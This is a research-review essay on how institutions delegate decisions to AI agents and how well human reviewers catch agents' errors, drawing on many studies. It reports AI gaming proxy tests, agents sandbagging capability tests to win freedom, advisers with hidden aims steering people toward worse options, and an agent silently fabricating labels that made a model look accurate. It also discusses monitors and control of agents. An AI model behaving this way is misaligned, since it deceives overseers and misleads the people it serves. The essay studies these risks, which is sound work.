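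An agent without private benefits can still pursue the wrong goal. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) replaces the private benefit with a proxy score, a measure that stands in for what the firm wants. For example, the agent might use computing capacity to pass performance tests without delivering the software they were supposed to test. It diverts capacity until the gain in score no longer outweighs the lost business income.

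Aghion and Tirole also treat α as known and fixed, though they mention that a firm could raise it by recruiting and training the right people. With an AI agent, the institution doesn't initially know α, and an update to the agent may suddenly change it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) therefore proposes continually adjusting an agent's authority as evidence about the agent comes in. That works only if someone keeps producing the evidence. A committee that approves everything without reading it never finds out which choices it would have disagreed with, so it can't tell whether α is 0.9 or 0.5.

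α may also vary from one kind of decision to another. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing over every decision requires almost perfect alignment (agreement between the agent's aims and the institution's), while handing over particular kinds can be rational with much less. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study an AI that may be either aligned or misaligned, and ask which people's cases it should decide. A cautious institution should start with those whose outcomes are most uncertain. This sounds backwards, but when the right answer is nearly certain, a good AI has little to add and a bad one has plenty to spoil.

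Testing an agent before giving it authority does not always help. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume that an agent can hide an ability in a test but can't fake one it lacks. If more capable agents are also better aligned, the institution can reward good test results with wider permissions. No agent then gains by underperforming, and the institution does as well as if it had known the agent's abilities and aims. If more capable agents are worse aligned, the institution would want to restrict the strong ones more tightly. A strong agent could then gain freedom by pretending to be weak, so the test results are useless and the institution can do no better than set the same limits for every agent.

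Bergemann and colleagues also find that, in a simplified setting, even a weak and biased monitor can get a stronger agent to act exactly as people want, provided the designer carefully chooses which rewards the monitor can set. This finding is more useful to AI developers than to a university that buys its agent from one, because the university can set permissions but usually has no influence over the agent's training.

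Aghion and Tirole assume that a manager's subordinates work on independent tasks. A university that uses one model in 20 departments is closer to having one subordinate who does 20 jobs. Suppose each department's agent has a 10% chance of making an unsuitable choice. With 20 independent subordinates, an average of two choices will be unsuitable, and the chance that all 20 are is practically zero. With 20 copies that always err together, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 choices are unsuitable. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors don't average out within a firm or across firms that use the same agent. A second copy of the model is also a poor reviewer, because it is likely to make the same errors as the first.

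Shared errors are at least easier for a committee with little time to find. If 20 copies of an agent misread the same eligibility rule, a careful reader can discover the problem in any one copy's files, whereas reading one clerk's files reveals little about 19 others who each make their own mistakes.

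## How an agent's advice shapes the choices left to people

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a committee that becomes informed chooses the option it prefers, whatever the AI agent proposes. In practice, people often inform themselves by reading what the agent has prepared, so the agent can influence what they want before they approve anything.

In the university research office, for example, the agent selects the evidence that the grants committee sees. Its half-page summary of an application may include the applicant's publications and leave out a referee's doubts about the method. Such gaps are hard to notice because an incomplete summary looks much like a complete one. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the similar example of a researcher who has an agent review the literature and needs to check whether it overlooked conflicting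 evidence.

The agent also ranks the applications, which affects where the committee spends its time. This can be very useful. Bono (2025), of Microsoft, ran a randomised trial of a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as possible phishing (fraudulent messages, often meant to steal passwords) and explains its verdicts. Compared with a control group, security analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Both the ranking and the explanations made the analysts more efficient. Ranking applications differs from identifying phishing because two professors can disagree without either being wrong.

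The agent's list then becomes the default. If the committee does nothing, the top 20 applicants get the grants, and a professor who wants to add a name has to argue for removing another. The agent has already written a paragraph of reasons for each applicant's rank, while the professor has to start from scratch.

Language models often take sides without being told to. *BiasLab* (2026) found that on contested workplace questions such as remote work and gaps in employment, models showed consistent preferences instead of summarising the evidence neutrally. They uniformly favoured using AI in hiring, so the paper advises organisations not to rely on a model's own assessment when deciding whether to adopt it.

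### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

When a person and an agent agree, it is hard to tell whether the agent influenced the person or the person would have made the same choice anyway. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, solved this problem by assigning the agent's preferences at random. They did the study at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of working out what causes what) to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to offer the programme to all its farms or end it, and required a productivity gain of about 3–4%. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, and submitted an estimate of the gain and a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions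 they had to make:

- **Outcome:** measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost.
- **Method:** compare farms' productivity levels after adjusting for other differences, or compare how productivity changed over time in each group.
- **Coverage:** assess the programme for all member farms or only for those enrolled.
- **Weighting:** count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.
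- **Recommendation:** roll out the programme or discontinue it.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip the analyst did not know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Suppose analysts adopt the agent's option in a share *d* of decisions and otherwise follow their own inclination, which matches the agent's option half the time. Then *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86, so *d* = 0.72, which matches the 72-percentage-point effect Herdağdelen and colleagues report (p < 0.001). The agent therefore had real authority over nearly three-quarters of the choices, although formal authority over all of them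 stayed with the analysts.

The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). This is not strong evidence that the agent had no influence, because a rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the data are consistent with any effect between about zero and 35 points.

The agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. Suppose the programme raises yield per hectare by 5%, but farms have to spend more, so yield per unit of cost rises by only 1%. An analyst who uses the first measure will recommend rolling the programme out, and one who uses the second will recommend ending it. In an exploratory analysis, just the four coin flips on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

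Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code describes a division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This arrangement may be less safe than it sounds, because in the farming task, decisions about how to do the analysis largely determined what the analysts recommended.

### Whose decision it felt like

More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that nobody guessed the agent's position had been set in advance, and that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their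 recommendations as the others.

People felt that they were deciding for themselves, even though a coin flip determined most of their choices. An institution therefore can't find out how much influence an agent has by asking its staff.

Even before AI agents existed, professionals misjudged what influenced their decisions. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as they did students. The students admitted this influence, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

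### The benefits of using the agent

The agent may also have made the analyses much better. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If these differences are roughly right, an institution would have good reason to keep the agent and accept some of its influence.

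But this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because the analyses without AI were not part of the randomised comparison. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, and the coin flips decided only what it favoured. IT之家 doesn't report how many analyses were done without AI or who did them. This matters because less experienced analysts would have made more mistakes with or without an agent.

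In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), twenty professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company uses for hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more likely to break the task into parts and check the agent's work, at the expense of completing more of the test. The finding is tentative because the sample was small, but it is compatible with the figures from the farming task. Using an agent may be better than working alone, but delegating most of the work to it may be worse than delegating some.

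Expertise helped less in the farming task. IT之家 reports that the agent's influence did not reliably vary with research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI. Expertise probably helps people more when an answer is wrong than when they must choose between two acceptable ones.

The main result has limits too. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the registration protects less well against fitting the analysis to the results. An effect of 72 points is unlikely to depend on that. The more important limits are that the study used only one task, with synthetic data, and that the analysts were new to the subject of farming. Almost a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. The agent also had instructions to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent may push less hard.

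### Why it matters when both options are acceptable

One could object that the agent did no harm, because it never led an analyst to an indefensible choice. Analysts' own preferences are partly accidents of where they trained, and a coin flip isn't obviously a worse basis for a choice. People also influence one another in this way. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later ones towards it. The coin flips varied only the agent's position, so we can't tell from them whether a persuasive colleague would have had as much influence.

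But colleagues differ from one another, while copies of a model tend to choose the same options. When the researchers ran an agent without assigning it a position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose ten teams evaluate the farming programme. If five recommend rolling it out and five recommend ending it, the board learns that the answer depends on the method. If all ten use the same agent and nine agree, the board may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

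A reviewer who looks only for mistakes will also miss the problem, because yield per hectare is a good measure. But choosing it over yield per unit of cost is partly a decision about what the cooperative wants from its farms, and the board might have preferred to make that decision itself.

### Persuasion and deferral

A person defers to an agent when more than one answer is defensible and they choose an option because the agent favours it. An analyst who has weighed the agent's argument and would have accepted it from anyone has instead been persuaded.

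The farming trial can't fully separate persuasion from deferral. Analysts who repeated the agent's arguments may have found them convincing, or may have needed something to write when asked for a justification. When the agent opposed a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, 53 points more than when the agent agreed. Either persuasion or deferral could explain this. But KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so it seems doubtful that they had weighed the options.

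Even if the agent really persuaded the analysts, its advice was a problem because it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. If the coin had landed the other way, most analysts would have heard good reasons for the opposite choice and accepted those. When people hear a good case for only one side, they can think carefully about it and still leave the decision to whoever chose that side.

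*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied hiring decisions made with an AI that gave no arguments, which ruled out persuasion by argument. The analysis covers 1,526 hiring tasks across 16 occupations, completed by 528 US adults recruited online. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention would choose three of the other four, and their shortlist would have either a White or a non-White majority.

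Participants did one task without AI and three with simulated recommendations, which only marked candidates as recommended or not. The recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For moderate bias, the researchers used rates that they had measured in real language models, or reversed them. With severe bias, the AI recommended every qualified candidate of one group and none of the other. For high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, the results were:

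| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Probability of a mostly White shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased advice almost exactly. They followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs such as housekeeper.

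When the AI was severely biased towards non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who afterwards rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than they were without AI. Following a bare recommendation can be sensible if two candidates look equally good and the AI is usually right, but that doesn't explain why these participants followed recommendations they rated as poor. The result is better evidence of deferral than anything in the farming trial.

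The participants were not professional recruiters, and no real jobs depended on their choices. The candidates were also closely matched, which made it easy to go along with the AI. Still, each shortlist was defensible by itself, and a company would see the discrimination only by looking at many of them together.

Advice can also move people towards options that are worse for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment on this that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. The 233 participants, who gave 699 observations, rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser about a financial decision, such as buying a fitness tracker, or an emotional one, such as handling a fight with a friend. The researchers had designed one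 option to be the best. One adviser was neutral, a second had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and a third had both that aim and established techniques of influence.

The two advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. If 20% of people would otherwise prefer that option, for example, a fivefold increase in the odds raises that share to 56%. The largest actual shift was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

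One option in the experiment was better by design, so good reasons can't explain why people shifted towards another. Misleading reasons might have persuaded them, so the experiment doesn't show that they deferred to the agent. To separate persuasion from deferral, researchers could have an agent recommend the same option to everyone but give some people a strong argument, some a weak one and some none. If people followed the agent equally often in all three groups, its arguments would not be the reason they followed it.

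### Keeping the choice open

A simple remedy is to ask for the person's view before the agent gives its own. In the farming trial, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions. KIberblick suggests that people write down which way they lean before they prompt the agent.

The evidence suggests that this would help only somewhat. Analysts who had already taken the opposite side held to it 40% of the time, whereas analysts as a whole rejected the agent's option in only 14% of decisions. But the trial didn't require anyone to take a side early, and those who did may have had stronger opinions to begin with. Analysts who are required to write down a view may give it up more easily. Participants in Sabour's experiment rated their options before getting advice, and many still moved towards a worse one.

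The researchers also suggest having the agent present the best case for each option. This addresses the one-sidedness directly, but neither KIberblick nor IT之家 reports a test of it. The agent could still make one case more appealing than the others.

Turner proposes giving the agent standing instructions to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to know how the conclusions would change under the alternatives, which is fairly easy to test with an agent. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and the agent can run them all. A board that learns that nine of the 16 favour rolling out the programme knows much more than one that receives a single estimate. Someone still has to check that the agent has identified the right decisions to vary.

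Bias training has weaker support than its publicity suggests. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, before choosing candidates. According to a University of Washington release (2025), bias dropped 13% among those who did. In the paper, the effect of task order differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but no follow-up comparison between individual groups was statistically significant. The 13% drop is a trend that needs another study. Testing the AI for bias before anyone uses it seems a better first step, since participants who saw neutral recommendations chose candidates from both groups at similar rates.

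An institution can also measure deferral in its own decisions. The research office could take pairs of applications from past rounds that reviewers had rated equally, use a coin flip to pick which one the agent argues for, and ask the committee to choose. If the committee picks the agent's side 60% of the time, the earlier formula gives *d* = 0.2, so the agent is settling about a fifth of these choices. Professors who know about the exercise may read more carefully than usual, so deferral in real decisions could be higher.

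## How well people catch an agent's mistakes

In the farming trial, analysts who deferred to the agent were never wrong, because both options were acceptable. Agents also prepare many decisions that can be wrong, such as whether an applicant meets the eligibility rules or whether a travel claim has a matching receipt. Institutions have people review such decisions mainly to catch the agent's mistakes. But reviewers also make mistakes, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight.

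### The arithmetic of review

Three numbers determine whether review reduces errors:

- p is the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong.
- h is the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers catch and correct.
- f is the share of the agent's correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn.

On average, review removes p·h errors per decision and adds (1 − p)·f, so it reduces the number of errors only when p·h is greater than (1 − p)·f.

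Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers catch half of the errors and overturn 1% of the correct decisions. They fix 10 of the 20 errors but introduce 9.8 new ones, so review reduces the total from 20 to 19.8. If the agent improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong and the reviewers stay the same, they fix 5 errors and add 9.9, so review increases the total from 10 to 14.9.

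| Agent's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 9.5 | 34.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 9.9 | 14.9 |

Review reduces errors only when the agent's error rate is above f/(f + h), where f is the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn and h is the share of wrong decisions they correct. This break-even rate is just under 2% here, so the same reviewers can help with one version of an agent and do harm with the next. Overturning fewer correct decisions can matter as much as catching more wrong ones. If f were 0.1%, review of the better agent would leave about 6 errors instead of 14.9.

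Counting errors makes sense only if they all cost the same. Suppose the decisions are travel claims and p is 1%. The agent's errors are bad claims it pays, at an average loss of $250. The reviewers' errors are good claims they refuse, each of which takes $20 of staff time to correct. Review then saves 5 × $250 = $1,250 and costs 9.9 × $20 = $198, a net gain of $1,052, even though it increases the number of errors. If the two costs per error were swapped, review would save $100 and cost $2,475.

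Reviewers' time also costs money. At three minutes a claim and $30 an hour, reviewing all 1,000 claims costs $1,500, which is more than the $1,052 it saves. That is a good reason to review fewer travel claims. The same hours would be easy to justify if an error could deprive a student of a degree.

### People with AI compared with either alone

The best-known summary of the older evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be averaged. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

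The average hides a split. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). Two tasks from the same research team, with the same AI accuracy, show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
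| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply directly to institutions where people have the final say.

These experiments mostly used older AI that sorted cases into categories. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis, found much the same pattern in October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 effects) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 effects that allowed the comparison). Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses. The second comparison makes relying on only people or only AI look better than it would be in practice, because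 an institution often doesn't know beforehand whether its staff or its agent will do better.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which agents that operate a computer did better with a person involved than alone. But it also describes the agents of the time as seriously deficient, so these cases may be like the bird task and not contradict the pattern above. As agents improve, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel reviews.

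### Checking that makes people surer of a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies of how both biases affect people who know that an AI is usually, but not always, right.

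In one study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answer was right for three of the four. Participants guessed first, then questioned the AI and gave a final answer. Their first guesses were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71%. Accepting all of the AI's answers would have given them 75%.

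Participants added more errors than they fixed. The AI was wrong on 192 questions, and participants got 72 of these right, so h was 37.5%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI itself had given the right answer during the conversation. The participants' final score of 71% implies that they also got about 100 of the other 576 questions wrong, which makes f about 18%.

The other study gave people much more time. It paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question after reading the AI's answer. The AI was again right 75% of the time, and the freelancers 73–74%. On average, research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of the AI's claims made people more confident in its conclusion.

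Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered the best researchers' scores, but the possibility is worth testing in a larger study. The AI models in both studies date from 2023. A current model would make fewer errors on such questions, so reviewers would have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that they could mistakenly change.

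### Mistakes that look like finished work

Agents hand over completed work, so a reviewer may have to find one fault in something that otherwise runs well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted such faults in code. Each of 36 participants used an agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault but still passed them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

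Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, so h was 39%. They usually didn't suspect the faults they missed: in 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an institution can't rely on reviewers to say when a review is beyond their ability.

In a hiring test that Ma and colleagues gave to 20 professionals, participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data did not record who had left. By default, the agent made up who had left, using the same variables it then used to make predictions. The resulting model looked more than 90% accurate but did not predict real departures. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. Two experts noticed the circularity in their own models, and no novice did.

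Participants who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but graders rated their work no higher.

People may be better at finding mistakes when doing so requires knowing what a sensible result looks like. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who introduced, caught and fixed each error when a person and several agents ran experiments together. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person looked at plots and judged whether the results made physical sense, but almost never made the repairs. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of structure, and two agents then found and corrected the cause. Judging whether results make sense seems a better use of a reviewer than repeating checks that software can do.

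*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people should supervise the work as it happens. The hiring test partly supports this, since participants who steered the agent throughout tended to understand the result better. But notebooks by participants with a good understanding were only 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the rest, so a manager who judges staff by finished work will reward those who understood less.

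### Why some reviewers catch more

Expertise in the task matters more than experience with agents. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. How often participants used agents in their own work made no measurable difference.

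Experts also have to apply their expertise. Three of the eight experts in the hiring test scored zero on understanding their own model, and the low-scoring experts had left most of the work to the agent. One handed everything to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

Automation bias seems weaker when experts do the kind of task they do every day, perhaps partly because they can judge a case from the raw data, as Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) note in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. They reviewed 37 user studies and attribute many of the contradictions between them to vague tasks, missing context and too few tests with the system's intended users. The evidence that the bias is weaker in experts' everyday tasks is still mixed, because studies also conflict on whether domain experts show it.

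Radiologists reading scans can also give an AI's predictions too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which this kept the predictions from improving the radiologists' average performance. Experts like these may overturn too much of an agent's work, though they won't approve it without checking.

There is less evidence on incentives. Recchia and colleagues told half of the participants in their first study about a possible £6 bonus, which had no significant effect. But the bonus depended on how well another AI did when it imitated the participant's questioning, and nobody earned it. In the second study, a later group could earn $15 for each correct answer. They scored 74–75%, barely above the earlier group's 72–74%, and the instructions had changed too. Paying reviewers may help more when they aren't trying than when they are checking the wrong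 things.

Small amounts of effort can also matter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra work. If a committee member can accept a ranking with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it, the form lowers h.

Workload has a similar effect. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded people either accept whatever the AI recommends or stop using it, and that nobody yet knows why people differ. AI developers have too much material for people to review all of it.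 *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week.

In the programming study, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much it would help to read for longer. The participants who fixed faults also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading. Software that measures reviewers' activity by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate careful reviewers as idle.

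Rare errors are harder to find than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that people also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, because they become less willing to report anything. So as an agent improves, h and f probably both fall, which would make the table above too pessimistic about added errors and too optimistic about fixed ones. Two-thirds of the tasks in the programming study had a fault, far more than most offices would tolerate, so its 39% may overestimate what similar reviewers would catch in ordinary work.

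### Losing the skill to check

Someone who stops doing a task may gradually become worse at judging it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out such growths. Looking only at examinations done without the AI, they found that doctors detected at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

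That is a fall of about a fifth. If h fell by the same proportion in the earlier example, from 50% to 40%, reviewers of the agent with a 2% error rate would fix 8 errors and add 9.8, so review would make the results worse instead of leaving them about the same.

The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so different patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, which would be easier to reverse. A hospital could test which happened by withdrawing the AI for longer and checking whether detection recovers.

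An institution can run a milder version of this test. If professors on the grants committee assess a few applications each year without the agent's summaries, they get some practice, and the office can see whether their judgements are getting worse.

### What improves review

**Independent first judgements.** Forming a view before seeing the agent's may reduce errors as well as deferral. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has often been more accurate than either alone. The accuracy rates from the freelancer study show why. If a person is right 73% of the time, an AI is right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on about 62% of two-option questions and are right on 89% of those. The institution can then spend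 its time on the 38% where they disagree. In practice, both are more likely to err on hard questions, so the gain would be smaller.

However, a reviewer's first judgement helps only if it is better than a guess. Participants in both of Recchia's studies gave an answer or probability before they saw the AI's, but this didn't protect them, probably because most were close to guessing. A reviewer needs to do some real work on the case first, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

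**Arguments for both answers.** In their first study, Recchia and colleagues had half of the participants read the AI's case for each answer before questioning the AI. These participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did significantly better on the questions the AI had got wrong, though this comparison was exploratory. Showing people both cases takes few resources and is worth testing further.

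**Feedback.** Most experiments never tell participants whether they were right. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten that gave this feedback in any condition. When people saw the AI's explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the estimate was uncertain. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result.

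The programming study also suggests that feedback helps. Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice could also explain the improvement. Feedback is hard to arrange in many offices because nobody learns whether a rejected project would have succeeded.

Showing people more information doesn't reliably help them catch an agent's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing the AI's explanations or its confidence. In the freelancer study, a list of AI-written research questions did not improve accuracy, and in the first group of participants accuracy fell slightly, from 74% to 72%. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful.

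Better interfaces may help keep reviewers interested. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and they liked sharing cases with one another, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. The study did not measure how many errors they caught. Showing reviewers what happened to their corrections would require changing how the institution works as well as the interface.

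**Sampling.** Reviewing fewer cases leaves more time for each, and it works best when reviewers choose the risky ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 travel claims contain 6 of the 10 errors. Reviewing only those 100 saves about $730 and costs $150 in time, while reviewing all 1,000 saves $1,052 and costs $1,500. US rules for clinical laboratories similarly require a second person to recheck at least 10% of the cervical smears that seemed normal, including some chosen at random and some from high-risk patients.

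The random part shows whether the risky category is the right one, but a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer who checks 100 has a 37% chance of finding no errors, and a reviewer who catches half of them has a 61% chance. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, an office needs a perfect reviewer to check about 300 decisions and find no errors, or one who catches half to check about 600 and find none.

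**Planted errors.** Those figures depend on h, which can't be measured from ordinary review because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. The planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose as a basis for reviewers' pay can also be used to estimate h. Airport software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. An outside body sends clinical laboratories specimens for which it already knows the right results. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for using agents in drug development, also treats human review as a safeguard whose effectiveness needs direct testing.

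Suppose the research office plants 20 errors among the agent's eligibility decisions and reviewers catch 12. The office would estimate h at 60%, but with so few planted errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If reviewers also found 6 real errors, the agent probably made about 10, and reviewers missed about 4. The office can estimate f from the same exercise by having a second person check the decisions that reviewers overturned.

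Planted errors may improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, but it suggests that seeing one failure doesn't keep reviewers alert for long, so an institution would need to plant errors regularly.

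However, laboratory staff can often tell which specimens come from the outside body and may treat them with special care, so the results show what a laboratory can do at its best. The research office would therefore have to mix its planted errors into the normal queue. It would also have to keep a list of them so that, before the letters go out, someone can correct any that reviewers miss.

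## Universities and scholarly publishing

Academics have long checked one another's work through peer review. Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other researchers in the field read it and write reports, and an editor or committee then decides whether to accept it. Academic institutions have tested AI more thoroughly in peer review than in any other part of their work, using tens of thousands of real papers. There is much less evidence about AI in admissions, marking and university administration.

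### One AI review for every paper

In computer science, conferences publish papers much as journals do in other fields. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to assess them. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* how the organisers added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system assessed each paper in five stages, covering its problem framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

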